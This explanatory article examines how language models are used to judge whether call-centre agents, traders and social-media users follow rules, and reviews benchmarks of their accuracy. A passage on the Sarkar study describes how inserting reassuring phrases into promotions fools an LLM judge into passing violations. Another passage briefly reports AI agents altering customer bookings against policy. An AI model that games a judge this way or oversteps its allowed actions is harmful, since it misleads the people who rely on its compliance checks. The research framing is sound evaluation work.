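# When AI checks whether people follow rules: how well language models read the rules, and who checks them

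## How language models check whether people follow rules

Companies employ people to check whether staff and users follow rules, both those imposed on the company and those it sets itself. Supervisors listen to recorded phone calls, compliance officers read traders' messages, and moderators look at social media posts. Over the past few years, many companies have given part of this work to large language models, the text-processing AI systems behind chatbots. The model receives a rule and a record of what someone did, and outputs whether the person broke the rule. A model used this way is a compliance judge. Its output on a single case is a verdict, and a verdict of violation sent to someone for action or review is a flag, or alert.

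To judge whether someone followed a rule, a language model has to interpret the rule. For example, "Verify the customer's identity" leaves open whether a date of birth is enough. If the compliance department thinks it is, but the model treats it as insufficient, call-center agents lose marks for doing their job properly. This may happen on every such call, because the same model judges them all with the same instructions. The model's interpretation of the rules therefore needs monitoring too. Software companies sell finished products for monitoring people, but there is much less agreement on how to monitor the model's interpretation and who should do it.

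### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer rings a bank to change a billing address. The agent asks for a date of birth, checks it and makes the change. The bank's policy requires agents to verify identity before they change an account.

The phone system records the call and speech-recognition software transcribes it. The model can check a rule only against what the record contains. In Genesys' call-centre software, the model receives only the transcript and the evaluation form, without timestamps or tone of voice, according to the company's *AI scoring best practices*. The same guide offers a sample question about silences longer than 15 seconds, which the model could answer only if the transcript marked them. Transcription also adds errors. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that one financial firm had reached more than 92% accuracy with AI. If that figure counts words,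 a twenty-word legal disclosure could still contain one or two wrong words.

Next the rule has to become part of the prompt, the model's instructions. A regulator or legislature writes the law, the compliance department turns it into house policy, and someone turns the policy into a scorecard question with a few lines of guidance. In the tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the model answers each question from the transcript, using the guidance that the firm wrote for its human evaluators, according to AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)*. AWS's sample guidance on identity requires the agent always to ask for a membership ID and a postal code. Genesys' sample requires at least one credential and accepts date of birth. The agent who changed the billing address passes under Genesys' wording and fails under AWS's. The policy was the same in both cases, so the person who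 wrote the guidance decided the outcome. Both samples are only illustrations, and a real bank would write its own.

Small changes in how a rule is written can also change the verdict. In AWS's tool, double quotation marks make the model check for exact words, so an agent who wishes the customer a nice afternoon fails a check for "Have a nice day". *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small model for content moderation, cites earlier research in which minor changes of phrasing led to inconsistent verdicts. On trading desks, compliance staff can write the prompts themselves in plain English, but RTInsights' *Using AI to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Compliance* stresses that they must specify precisely how the model should question the messages. Vendors make some of these decisions for their customers. AWS's *StartEvaluationFormValidation* documents a feature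 that checks AI-scored questions against a set of best practices. Bloomberg sells ready-made surveillance policies, each for a defined risk scenario such as employees' personal trading, as A-Team Insight reported, and a bank that buys one also adopts Bloomberg's view of what the scenario covers.

How much the writer of the form has to decide depends on the type of rule. Anyone can check whether a bright-line rule, such as a requirement to read out a set disclosure, has been met. A principle requires judgment, as with the British requirement that financial firms' communications with customers be "fair, clear and not misleading". Vendors advise their customers to avoid questions that require judgment. AWS advises against "highly subjective" ones, such as whether the agent was attentive. Genesys rejects "Was the agent empathetic?" and suggests asking whether the agent acknowledged the customer's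 issue with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I understand". This makes the verdict much easier to check, but it also changes the rule, because an agent who is no help at all can pass by saying "I'm sorry", and a considerate agent who never uses such a phrase may fail. The writer of the form now decides what counts as empathy, which used to be up to the supervisor who listened to the call.

Bright-line rules need careful wording too. Genesys' sample form includes a question on whether the agent complied with mandatory disclosures. Its example of a "Yes" is a line in which the agent declines to give account details before verifying the caller's identity. That is a security notice, which may or may not be the disclosure that a particular law requires. A firm that copied the question without naming its own disclosures would not be telling the model which ones to check for.

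The model then produces its answer. In AWS's tool, the answer comes with a justification and references to points in the transcript. Where the prompt leaves something open, the answer depends on the model's training, which an outside company has often done. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of industry respondents and 65% of regulators reported internal workflows that run on external foundation models, meaning general-purpose models from another company. In *GenAI*, a chapter of guidance new for 2026, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists incorrect interpretation of rules, regulations or policies as a risk for firms to consider.

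The software turns the answers into a score, and the firm decides what score or single failed question triggers a flag. On large platforms, as Chakrabarti and colleagues describe, the system sorts cases by confidence or severity, acts on some automatically and sends others to human reviewers. A reviewer who looks at a flag interprets the rule again and may correct the model, but nothing guarantees that anyone will look. In the preview version of AWS's tool, a manager had to press a button for each question, for up to five questions per call, and could change the recommended answer. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024) announced that the software could fill in and submit the whole evaluation for any or all of an agent's calls. If the bank uses that setting, the result for the agent who asked only for a date of birth goes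 into the record that managers use for coaching without anyone having reviewed it.

### Call centres, trading desks and platforms

Call centres judge employees or contractors against a scorecard that mixes legal requirements with house standards on greetings and courtesy. Until recently, supervisors checked very few of an agent's calls. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts manual checking at less than 5% of conversations. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025) gives five evaluations per agent per month as an example of a company's policy, and mentions that regulations and union agreements can also require a certain number. Genesys, by contrast, allows up to 50 AI scoring requests per agent per day. A single flag has minor consequences for an agent, perhaps a lower score and a talk with a manager, but a model that misreads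 a scorecard question can now repeat the mistake across most of an agent's working day.

Most published figures on adoption in call centres come from companies that sell the software or advise on it. In IBM's *Ensuring call-center compliance to mitigate risk*, an undated customer story, the chief executive of ExpertSource, a call-centre firm, reported going from checking 2% of calls to checking 100%. The story is about machine learning and may not involve a language model. Most call centres probably still don't check every call. Lead Advisors' *AI-Assisted Call QA* (2026), a vendor's blog post, cites the trade magazine Call Centre Helper for the claim that most contact centres still rely on manual teams, which review 8% to 12% of calls. That is more than McKinsey's estimate, and neither number is reliable enough to show more than that people review a small minority of calls.

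On trading desks, the rules come mainly from securities law and the bank's own code of conduct, and the material to check is an enormous stream of messages and calls. The traditional filter is a lexicon, a growing list of words and phrases, and any message that contains one of them goes to a human reviewer. Lexicons produce many false alerts because almost any phrase can be innocent or illicit depending on context, as Mint, an Indian newspaper, explained. Behavox (2024), a surveillance vendor, told the US derivatives regulator in a letter that a lexicon looks for keywords near other keywords, while a language model processes the full sentence and can tell whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one.

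A bank can use the model to read messages and raise alerts directly, or it can keep its older methods for raising alerts and use the model to discard the false ones. In an interview with A-Team Insight, an executive at the vendor Global Relay argued that direct detection, which the company sells, works far better. A model that only filters alerts can clear people whom the lexicon caught, rightly or wrongly, but it cannot flag anyone whom the lexicon missed. A wrong flag can have more serious consequences here than in a call centre, because an alert can lead to an internal investigation of a trader, and a regulator may then open its own case.

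Many banks have begun to adopt AI for surveillance, but only to a limited extent. In a 2026 survey by the research company 1LoD, around 70% of firms were piloting or deploying it and none considered it ready to be fully embedded, according to Global Relay. That figure combines pilots with working systems and covers AI in general, not just language models. Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank is developing a language model with Google Cloud to spot anomalies in orders, trades and market moves. Somebody still has to decide whether each anomaly broke a rule. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 90% of institutions in another 1LoD study still work with heavy volumes of alerts.

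FINRA's observations make the practice look less common than vendors' pages suggest. FINRA (2025) listed the fourteen types of generative AI use that it saw most often at its member firms. The list does not name judging whether staff comply with rules, although "classification" and "pattern recognition" could include it. FINRA's guidance for 2026 puts summarizing documents and extracting information at the top. Regulators also use AI for supervision. FINRA runs algorithms over hundreds of billions of market events a day and its staff investigate what looks suspicious, as its chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote in *Advancing FINRA’s Mission With AI*. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that by December 2026 agencies were also using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

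Content moderation is by far the largest of the three settings, covering billions of pieces of content. Platforms apply their own policies to members of the public. Chakrabarti and colleagues, two of whom run a company that makes moderation models, describe these policies as exacting codes that leave frontline reviewers very little discretion. In that respect, moderation was already nearly mechanical before language models. A flag can lead the platform to remove a post or close an account.

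Adoption has gone furthest in content moderation, at least at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools run on large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AI was handling about half of content review by June and that Meta aimed for 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* used the same report but limited the 90% to some types of content, which is the more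 cautious reading. It added that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Their interpretation of a policy therefore depends partly on its text and partly on how those reviewers applied it.

Meta and its staff disagree about the results. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) may eventually help settle this. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to the new system, and in October it asked the public how platforms should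 route cases to people and how to audit such a system.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A claim like "13% fewer mistakes" is hard to interpret without knowing which mistakes were counted and out of how many cases. In an invented example, agents broke a rule on 20 of 1,000 calls and followed it on the other 980.

| | Agent broke the rule | Agent kept the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the call | 16 | 49 | 65 |
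| Judge clears the call | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are real violations, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant calls that the judge flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are real violations, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The share of false alerts is the other 49 of those 65 flagged calls, or about 75%.

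People in the field often call the share of false alerts the "false-positive rate" as well, so two honest descriptions of this judge could give the figure as 5% and as 75%. The size of the gap depends on the base rate. If agents had broken the rule on 200 of the 1,000 calls, the same recall and the same 5% would produce 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so only 20% of the alerts would be false.

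Accuracy alone does not show this. The judge in the table is right on 947 of 1,000 calls (94.7%), but software that cleared every call without checking it would be right on 98%. McKinsey estimates that largely automated checking could exceed 90% accuracy, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring. It is hard to say how good that is without knowing how often agents fail each question.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the table, the model matches the correct answers on 94.7% of calls, while random flagging at the same rates would match them on about 91.8%. Kappa is the model's gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (94.7 − 91.8) / (100 − 91.8), or roughly 0.36.

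All of these measures depend on somebody having already sorted the calls into the two columns correctly. McKinsey's steps for setting up a system include checking the model's scores against a validation dataset, which usually consists of calls that people have scored. If those people misread the rule, a model that repeats their mistake will count as accurate.

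## What counts as a correct reading of a rule, and how often models reach it

Whether a model has misread a rule depends on what the rule means, which people can determine from its text, its purpose, the past decisions of whoever owns the rule, or the judgment of a panel of experts. These standards agree on easy cases but can differ on hard ones, where a verdict may be correct by one standard and wrong by another.

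### The agent who paraphrased a disclosure

Suppose an investment firm requires its agents to give customers this warning: "Your capital is at risk and you may get back less than you invested." An agent says instead, "You could lose money on this and end up with less than you put in." The paraphrase is accurate, but it is unclear whether the agent followed the rule.

If the policy requires agents to read the warning word for word, the agent broke it. If it only requires them to give the warning, it's unclear whether a paraphrase counts. The warning is presumably meant to make customers understand the risk, and this customer probably understood it at least as well as they would have from the official wording. But the firm may also want to prove to a regulator that every customer heard the same approved sentence, which it can't do if agents paraphrase.

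Past decisions may be a better guide. If the compliance department has reviewed twenty paraphrased warnings and passed them all, agents have good reason to think paraphrasing is allowed. But a new rule has no such history, and earlier reviewers may have contradicted each other. A panel of experts can decide any case, but if only the majority's answer is recorded, a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

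A firm can settle a dispute over a house rule by saying what it meant, but a regulator or court ultimately decides what a law means, so the firm's own reading of a law may be wrong.

Researchers who build tests for models have to make the same choices. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) scores phone calls to health insurers separately on whether the caller obtained the required information and whether the caller asked for it first. If the insurer's employee mentions that a plan is active before the caller asks, the call passes the first test and fails the second. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that other organizations might treat volunteered information differently, but the separate scores at least let readers see which choice was made.

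Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Rules*, used rules written by experts to check company statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act, which requires a company's principal governing body to approve its statement. One statement said that the boards of all three companies it covered had approved it. The dataset's correct answer was that the statement did not comply, apparently because joint statements have to meet further conditions. Many readers would accept the statement, and the model Xu and colleagues trained got it wrong.

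*Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the compliance of AI systems rather than people. The system uses a checklist that turns legal duties into yes-or-no questions, and the paper concedes that experts might contest how it does this. A single researcher wrote the checklist, and no outside expert validated it.

### What a score can show when experts disagree

Suppose one expert writes the answer key and a second, equally qualified expert would dispute 20% of it. A model that reads the rule exactly as the second expert does will score 80%. The score doesn't show whether the other 20% of its answers are mistakes or a defensible alternative reading. A model that scores 95% may have learned the first expert's habits as well as the rule.

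Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, show how this happens even among trained graders. Three examiners scored the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All three had the same official grading regulation and model answers. Their agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two people.

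Nearly all the disagreement came from one of the three questions. Some candidates reached the right conclusion on it without citing the section of the code that decides the case, and the regulation doesn't specify how to grade such an answer. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions but −0.34 on the five answers to this one, which means the examiners agreed less than they would have by chance.

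The researchers then gave the same material to 26 language models. On the disputed answers, 22 of the models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three scored between that range and the strict examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, though not consistently. Three leading models agreed with each other far more than the humans did, with an alpha of 0.77 over all 15 answers.

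This split comes from only three answers and one dissenting examiner, so the exact proportions mean little. But it is a good reason not to treat agreement among models as evidence that a rule has only one reading. A firm that chooses the model that best matches a panel's average favours the majority's reading wherever the rule is silent. If the firm's own compliance department holds the minority view, the model will be wrong on every such case, and adding a second or third model probably won't reveal the problem.

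### Simulated contact-centre calls

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more detailed tests of models on contact-centre rules. It measures whether models can find the exact turn at which an agent broke a guideline. It was developed at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Cresta, which sells contact-centre software. Labelling real calls that precisely is expensive, and privacy rules often restrict their use, so the researchers simulated 318 dialogues: 85 with an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 with an insurer.

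The researchers started from real companies' guidelines and had a language model write more. Some guidelines apply to the whole call, such as showing empathy. Some set out the steps of a task, such as booking a flight, and others apply only when something triggers them, such as a request for a human agent. One model then played the customer and another the agent. To create violations, the researchers altered 30% of the steps in the agent's instructions and, half the time, one of the triggered guidelines as well. A turn counted as a violation whenever the agent acted on an altered instruction. The average dialogue had 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations, which is probably far more violations than on real calls.

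The tested models received the original guidelines and the dialogue. For each of the agent's turns, they had to name the guideline that applied and say whether the agent had broken it. Yang and colleagues report three measures. On compliant turns, the model had to name the right guideline and find no violation. On violating turns, it only had to notice the violation. A whole conversation counted as correct only if the model got the guideline and the verdict right on every turn.

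The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three industries, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Compliant turns fully right | Violating turns caught | Whole conversations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

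The last row shows a small open model that the researchers trained on 1,400 examples, all from the airline. It still caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries and got more whole conversations right. That suggests training on the task can matter more than size. But the same process produced both the training examples and the test, so the model may have partly learned what that process's violations look like.

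Yang and colleagues also sorted GPT-5's errors by hand and found that 119 of the 208 errors on compliant turns were cases where it picked the wrong guideline. In their example, an agent says a polite goodbye after arranging a transfer. GPT-5 correctly finds no violation but assigns the turn to the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. That mistake wouldn't count against the agent, so GPT-5's error rate of 7% to 8% on compliant turns is not a false-positive rate and probably overstates how often it would wrongly flag an agent.

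Many of the other errors would have counted against an agent. In 25 of them, GPT-5 was stricter than the guideline, for example by demanding exact words where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. One guideline required agents to read back "the exact timeframe" of the documents a customer wanted. The customer had asked for "this year's policy term" and the agent repeated the phrase, but GPT-5 found a violation because the agent gave no calendar dates. In another 25 cases, GPT-5's reasoning was faulty. In one, a customer cancelled a policy "effective today" and the agent recorded that day's date, as the guideline required, but GPT-5 called the date arbitrary.

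GPT-5 was too lenient on turns that violated a guideline. In 180 of its 256 errors on these turns, it missed the violation because it matched the agent's action to a different guideline. In 41 it accepted behaviour that only resembled what the guideline required, and in 33 it overlooked important evidence, such as an agent's failure to request a document. A firm can't correct both this leniency and the wrong flags on compliant turns by telling the model to be stricter, since that would probably produce more wrong flags.

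Some of the supposed misses are debatable. One airline guideline told agents to transfer customers with damaged wheelchairs "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent began taking the claim itself, in the chat. The answer key counts this as a violation because no transfer took place, while GPT-5 accepted it as a claims workflow. The answer key's reading is defensible from the guideline's wording, but GPT-5 may be right if the guideline's purpose was to get a claim started.

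The scores on violations also come from a deliberately hard test. Yang and colleagues kept an altered guideline only if another language model had failed to detect the violation it caused. Ordinary violations are probably easier to detect. The selection could also have let in errors, since the model may sometimes have found no violation because there was none. A human expert who checked 100 of the model's decisions agreed with 84. The results date from April 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

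Adding the policy to a model's prompt can turn it from too lenient to too strict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested models as judges of how AI agents, rather than people, handled 2,160 simulated airline and retail requests. In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed a customer's data when the policy didn't allow it, for instance by cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled. The standard judge passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, whether or not it had the policy. A stronger model passed 6 without the policy. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but failed most of the episodes that the agent had handled correctly.

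No method Im tested judged the agent's compliance with the policy more accurately than answering "compliant" every time, which matched the human labels in 68.8% of episodes. The strongest judge with the policy in its prompt matched them in 46%. The human labels were also uncertain, since the two annotators agreed in only 65% to 74% of cases. Repeating the test would not have revealed the low accuracy, because the standard judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice.

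### From single answers to whole calls

Scores for whole conversations are so much lower than scores for single turns mainly because of arithmetic. Suppose a scorecard has ten questions and a model answers each one correctly 87% of the time. If an error on one question has no bearing on the others, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.87 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

About 25% of calls would have no errors, and the average call would have 1.3 wrong answers. To get 90% of calls entirely right, the model would need to be about 99% accurate on each question.

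Real errors tend to cluster. A bad transcript may cause five wrong answers on one call and not affect the next, so more than 25% of calls could be free of error. The share would be 87% in the extreme case, where each call is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The effect of one wrong answer depends on the scorecard. The agent loses 10 points out of 100 if the ten questions count equally, but can lose all 100 if the question is one that fails the whole call.

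Kulkarni and colleagues' dataset has 50 real calls and 1,000 synthetic ones. An AI agent phoned health insurers to find out whether a patient's plan covered certain drugs, so most of the conduct under review was the agent's. The real calls averaged 71 turns. Two annotators labelled each one and reached a kappa of 0.95, far above the agreement among the Thai examiners. Agreement was probably high largely because the rules specify who has to ask for each piece of information and who has to answer.

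The models had to find the passage for each step on the checklist, such as identifying the patient or confirming coverage. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found about 73% of the passages, but it found every passage in only 2 of the 50 real calls (4%). Kulkarni and colleagues point out that multiplying the 73% rate across a ten-step call gives about the same figure, since 0.73¹⁰ is about 0.04.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models the right passages and asked only whether the call had complied. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on about 93% of the steps. On the real calls, its overall verdict was correct 88% of the time for information and 96% for procedure. These results are much better than 93% accuracy on each of ten steps would suggest, partly because many calls ended early. In 27 of the 50, the insurer found no record of the patient, so the later steps did not apply. On the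 synthetic calls, which used more of the checklist, the overall verdict was correct 81% of the time for information and 86% for procedure.

A working system would probably perform somewhere between the results of these two tests. The 4% is too low as a measure of verdicts, because for most steps the test marked a passage wrong if it began or ended one turn off, and a model can still reach the right verdict from such a passage. A deployed judge has to find the evidence itself, so the 88% and 96% are too high. The main results are for small, fast models from 2024 and 2025. Larger ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, located somewhat more passages but still rarely got a whole call right. Location also matters to an agent who wants to contest a flag, because a reviewer sent to the wrong part of a 71-turn call may not find the evidence.

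### Principles and other rules that call for judgment

A model's accuracy can vary a lot from one rule to the next, even within the same law. Xu and colleagues had models read sentences from Australian companies' statements on modern slavery and decide whether each met a given criterion. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on whether the right body had approved the statement, but between 0.41 and 0.71 on the other eight criteria. The criteria on describing supply chains and describing risks were among the hardest, at about 0.42 each.

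Whether a rule is a bright line or a principle doesn't fully explain how well models read it. GPT-4o scored only 0.41 on whether someone had signed the statement, which is about as plain a requirement as a law can contain. Three examples in the prompt raised that to 0.64. Xu and colleagues also trained a far smaller model, with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), by rewarding it for answers that followed the experts' rules. It averaged 0.64 across the nine criteria, slightly above the 0.62 that GPT-4o reached with examples.

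Principles are harder to test because the right answer is harder to determine. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tries to test them with Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. The LLM judge had to decide whether each promotion satisfied one of two principles of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

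The judge was gpt-oss, an open model with 120 billion parameters. On ordinary promotions, it was right 96% of the time on the first principle and 74% on the Consumer Duty. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The Consumer Duty may have been harder because a reader can largely tell from the text whether a promotion is misleading, whereas a good outcome also depends on who buys the product and what happens to them afterwards, though Sarkar's results don't establish the reason.

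Sarkar then took promotions that broke the principles and inserted reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". The substance was supposed to stay the same, so the correct verdict was still a violation. On the Consumer Duty, the judge's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.27 because it treated the statements as true and passed most of the promotions. On the other principle, it still scored 0.92. Sarkar suggests this is because the statements added there were general claims, such as that the promotion gave a fair picture, which are easier to discount than a specific fact about the client. A simple method that compares the wording of texts scored 0.67 on the altered Consumer Duty cases, better than the judge, because the added phrases had little effect on it. On ordinary promotions, the same kind of method did no better than guessing.

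This kind of failure matters when the person being judged knows about the judge. A marketing team that sees its drafts pass whenever they contain certain phrases will probably add the phrases, whether or not they are true.

Sarkar ran a second judge, Kimi K2.6, from another family of models. On ordinary promotions, the two judges agreed well about the first principle (kappa 0.85) and moderately about the Consumer Duty (0.49). On the altered Consumer Duty cases, their agreement was close to chance (0.16). Sarkar concludes that the model is at fault, not the test cases. The low agreement does show that the verdict depends heavily on which model a firm buys, but the judges could also have disagreed because the cases are unclear, and the kappa values can't establish which judge was right.

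The cases may well be unclear. Sarkar alone decided the correct answers, with no outside annotator, although the criteria were fixed and published before any scoring. The scenarios came from the same model that served as the main judge. The test is also very small, with only 28 altered promotions for both principles together, so an accuracy of 0.27 probably means about 4 correct out of 15. Even on the ordinary Consumer Duty cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.87. The drop is too large to be just noise, but the exact figures would probably change in a bigger test with several expert labellers.

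### Pasting a moderation policy into the prompt

Platforms used to need several steps to turn a written policy into automatic decisions. Policy staff wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label large numbers of posts, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. With a language model, a platform can skip the labelling and paste the policy into the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Spotify employees, examines this practice. The main attraction of the practice is speed, because a platform can change the policy just by editing the prompt.

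However, the written policy contains only part of what moderators know. Moderators and annotators used to test a draft on invented cases, discuss the difficult ones and report unclear wording. This gave them a shared understanding of the policy, which the classifier learned from their labels. Palla and colleagues add that a large set of labels evens out individual annotators' mistakes, whereas a prompt has to convey every nuance by itself. A model that receives only the policy doesn't see any past decisions, though a few examples in the prompt can make up for some of this.

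The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Palla and colleagues collected 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists, and moderators labelled them by category, such as hate or self-harm. GPT-4o-mini then classified the requests using several versions of the same policy. It was most accurate when the policy was organised into bullet points and sections, and least accurate when the policy was wordy. Two other versions, one with changed punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had nearly the same accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. Whose requests were blocked would therefore have depended partly on wording that nobody regarded as part of the policy. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

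Neumann, Turk and colleagues take the objection further in a July 2026 position paper, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. They argue that better models would not solve the underlying problem, because moderation is a form of self-government in which moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal, and the community's norms change as a result. In their view, pasting the policy into a prompt reduces this process to one text written for a machine. Volunteers who stop applying the rules lose the experience they need to revise them, and communities may start rewording their rules to suit the model.

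Neumann and colleagues also argue that a platform cannot set firm rules through its prompt, because the company that built the model can place its own instructions above the platform's. A rule in the prompt is just one more instruction, which the model may not follow. They conclude that models should only assist human moderators, since a model cannot be held responsible for a decision.

The paper has no experiments of its own, and its argument is stronger for volunteer-run forums, which could lose a good deal of local judgment, than for the largest platforms. Frontline reviewers on those platforms already had almost no discretion, so replacing them with a model removes less deliberation. The appeals process and the specialists who write the policy matter more there.

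CoPE, a small moderation model that Chakrabarti and colleagues released in December 2025, is the most direct reply to the technical objections. They released it before the paper by Neumann and colleagues, in response to the earlier criticism that prompting a model with a policy gives inconsistent results. Instead of using a general-purpose model, they trained one specifically to follow written policies.

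They train models on policies that contradict each other. The same post appears many times in the training data, each time with a different policy and the label that policy requires. One hate speech policy might prohibit even subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. A model that relied on a general sense of hate speech would keep getting some of these labels wrong, so it has to use the policy's text. Researchers can also delete the rule to test whether a model really uses it.

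Contradictory training only works if each policy gives a clear answer for each post. To make their policies clear enough, Chakrabarti and colleagues drafted a policy and had a language model reword it without changing the meaning. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same posts. Where the two labels differed, people reviewed the post and clarified the policy, and they repeated this until the labels almost always matched. This saved a great deal of manual labelling, but people would usually have missed an error that the tool made under both versions.

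The resulting model has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single digit indicating whether there is a violation. The table compares its F1 scores with those of GPT-4o, which received the same policies.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
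| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o scored very low on harassment because it found only 17% of the violations, though everything it flagged was a real violation. On toxic speech it flagged too much, and more than a third of its flags were wrong. A firm therefore can't measure a model's error rate on one policy and assume that it holds for the rest.

CoPE's results show that a small model can apply a clear written policy about as well as a much larger general model, and sometimes better. However, the larger model dates from 2024, and all the tests are in English. All the test sets in the table except Ethos came from the developers' own labelling process, which may favour CoPE. The two models tied on Ethos, an outside benchmark.

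CoPE's developers also restricted the kinds of policy it has to read. Human readers had to agree on how to apply each policy, with an F1 of at least 0.9, and no policy could require judgments about an author's intentions or the truth of a claim. Such policies leave little room for the kind of disagreement the Thai examiners had. A platform wanting to prohibit posts that make members feel unwelcome would first have to turn that principle into a detailed list, and whoever wrote the list would make many of the decisions that Neumann and colleagues want to leave to the community.

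## Whether the verdict depends on the rule or on something else

CoPE's developers trained it on contradictory policies because a model can often guess a verdict without reading the policy. Most compliance judges haven't had this training. A general-purpose model has learned from a lot of text about privacy, fraud and customer service, and it may find a violation just because the conduct sounds wrong. The model's verdicts will usually be right if the company's rules match what most people would expect, but they will go wrong when the company has an unusual rule, or when it changes a rule and the model keeps enforcing something like the old one.

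Researchers can detect this weakness by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal it, because a good guess and a careful reading produce the same verdict. In these tests, the verdict should change when the rule changes in a way that matters to the case, but not when only the wording of the question or an irrelevant fact about the person, such as a name, changes. A judge's rule dependence is the degree to which its verdict changes in response to such a rule change.

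### Changing the rule but not the conduct

Suppose an online shop has the rule "Agents must offer a refund if a parcel is over a week late." A customer calls about a parcel that is two weeks late. The agent apologises and sends a replacement, but doesn't offer a refund. A researcher can delete the rule, swap it for an unrelated one or negate it, and each time ask the model whether the agent complied.

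| Edit | Rule in the prompt | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents must offer a refund if a parcel is over a week late. | Violation |
| Delete | (none) | No violation, since there is no rule to break |
| Swap | Schools must keep attendance records for three years. | No violation |
| Negate | Agents must not offer a refund if a parcel is over a week late. | No violation |

A judge that applies the rule in its prompt changes its verdict after every edit, but one that relies on the idea that any decent shop would offer a refund may answer "violation" all four times. An ordinary accuracy test would count the second judge as a success because its first answer is correct.

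The edits don't always change the correct verdict. If the agent had offered the refund, "no violation" would be correct under the original rule and after the deletion or the swap. Only negating the rule would make the offer a violation.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, applied these edits to 3,946 cases. Each case pairs a rule with a description of what someone did, and the correct answers come from texts about regulatory enforcement. The cases cover 20 areas, including European privacy law, money laundering and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. About half of the cases are violations. For the swap, the researchers replaced the rule with a typical one from another area, chosen at random. For the negation, they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not", and left out rules that contain neither word.

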